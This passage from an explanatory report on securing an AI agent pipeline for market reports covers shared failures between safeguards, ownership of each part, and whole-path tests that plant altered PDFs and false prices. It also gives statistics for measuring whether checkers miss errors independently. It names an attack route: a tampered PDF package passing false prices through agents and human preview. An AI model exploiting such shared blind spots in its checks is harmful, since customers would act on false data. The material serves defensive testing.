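But simplifying a diagram can hide a shared failure. If the company drew one box called "document handling", the diagram would not show that the report agent and the account manager's preview use the same package. The company should split a box whenever two safeguards, or a safeguard and the thing it checks, depend on the same thing inside it.

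### Owners, tests and revisions

Microsoft says engineering, product and design teams share responsibility for threat modelling. Each team can then leave a problem to the others, and the developers in the market-report study asked for clear ownership. A path that crosses several teams therefore needs one named owner as well as an owner for each part. The owner of the whole path doesn't have to make every repair but must be able to bring the teams together and stop the reports.

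| Part of the path | Owner | Test | Changes that call for a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF package | Lead developer | Put a harmless altered version through the scan | New version, maintainer or source |
| Agents and filter | AI engineer | Feed altered prices to a test copy of the system | New model, prompt, tool, data source or permission |
| Preview and release | Head of customer service | Plant the same false price in a draft and its preview | New approval screen, staff or workload |
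| Whole path | Product manager | Follow one altered PDF through every safeguard | A newly shared component, a failed test or an incident |

The test of the whole path can reveal shared failures that the separate tests miss. Ghanem proposes measuring them by dividing a checker's miss rate on errors from the part it checks by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 suggests independence. If account managers miss 90% of the errors that come through the package but 20% of independently planted errors, the ratio is 4.5.

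A few tests are enough to detect a problem this large. An account manager who really missed only 20% of errors would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing seven or more out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards jointly miss no more than 0.2% of attacks, the company would need far more tests, about 1,500 without a miss.

Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny when reviewers approve more than 95% of requests, but planted errors are a better signal than an approval rate.

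Suppliers make some changes without warning. In Yang's experiment, the service answered nearly half the batches for one model with a version Yang had not requested. In most of those batches, the only sign was a field recording which version had replied. The market-report company should log that field and repeat its whole-path test when the version changes. Ghanem likewise recommends measuring independence again after every model update.

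The experts who worked with Gekker and colleagues ranked a framework for managing agents' risks over their whole life among both the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Such a framework has to cover changes in people's work as well as in software. If the number of customers doubles and the company hires nobody, each account manager has half as long to check each draft, though no code has changed. A change at the customer's end can matter just as much. If the buyer starts using an agent that places orders directly from the report, the last person who might have questioned a strange price no longer reads it.
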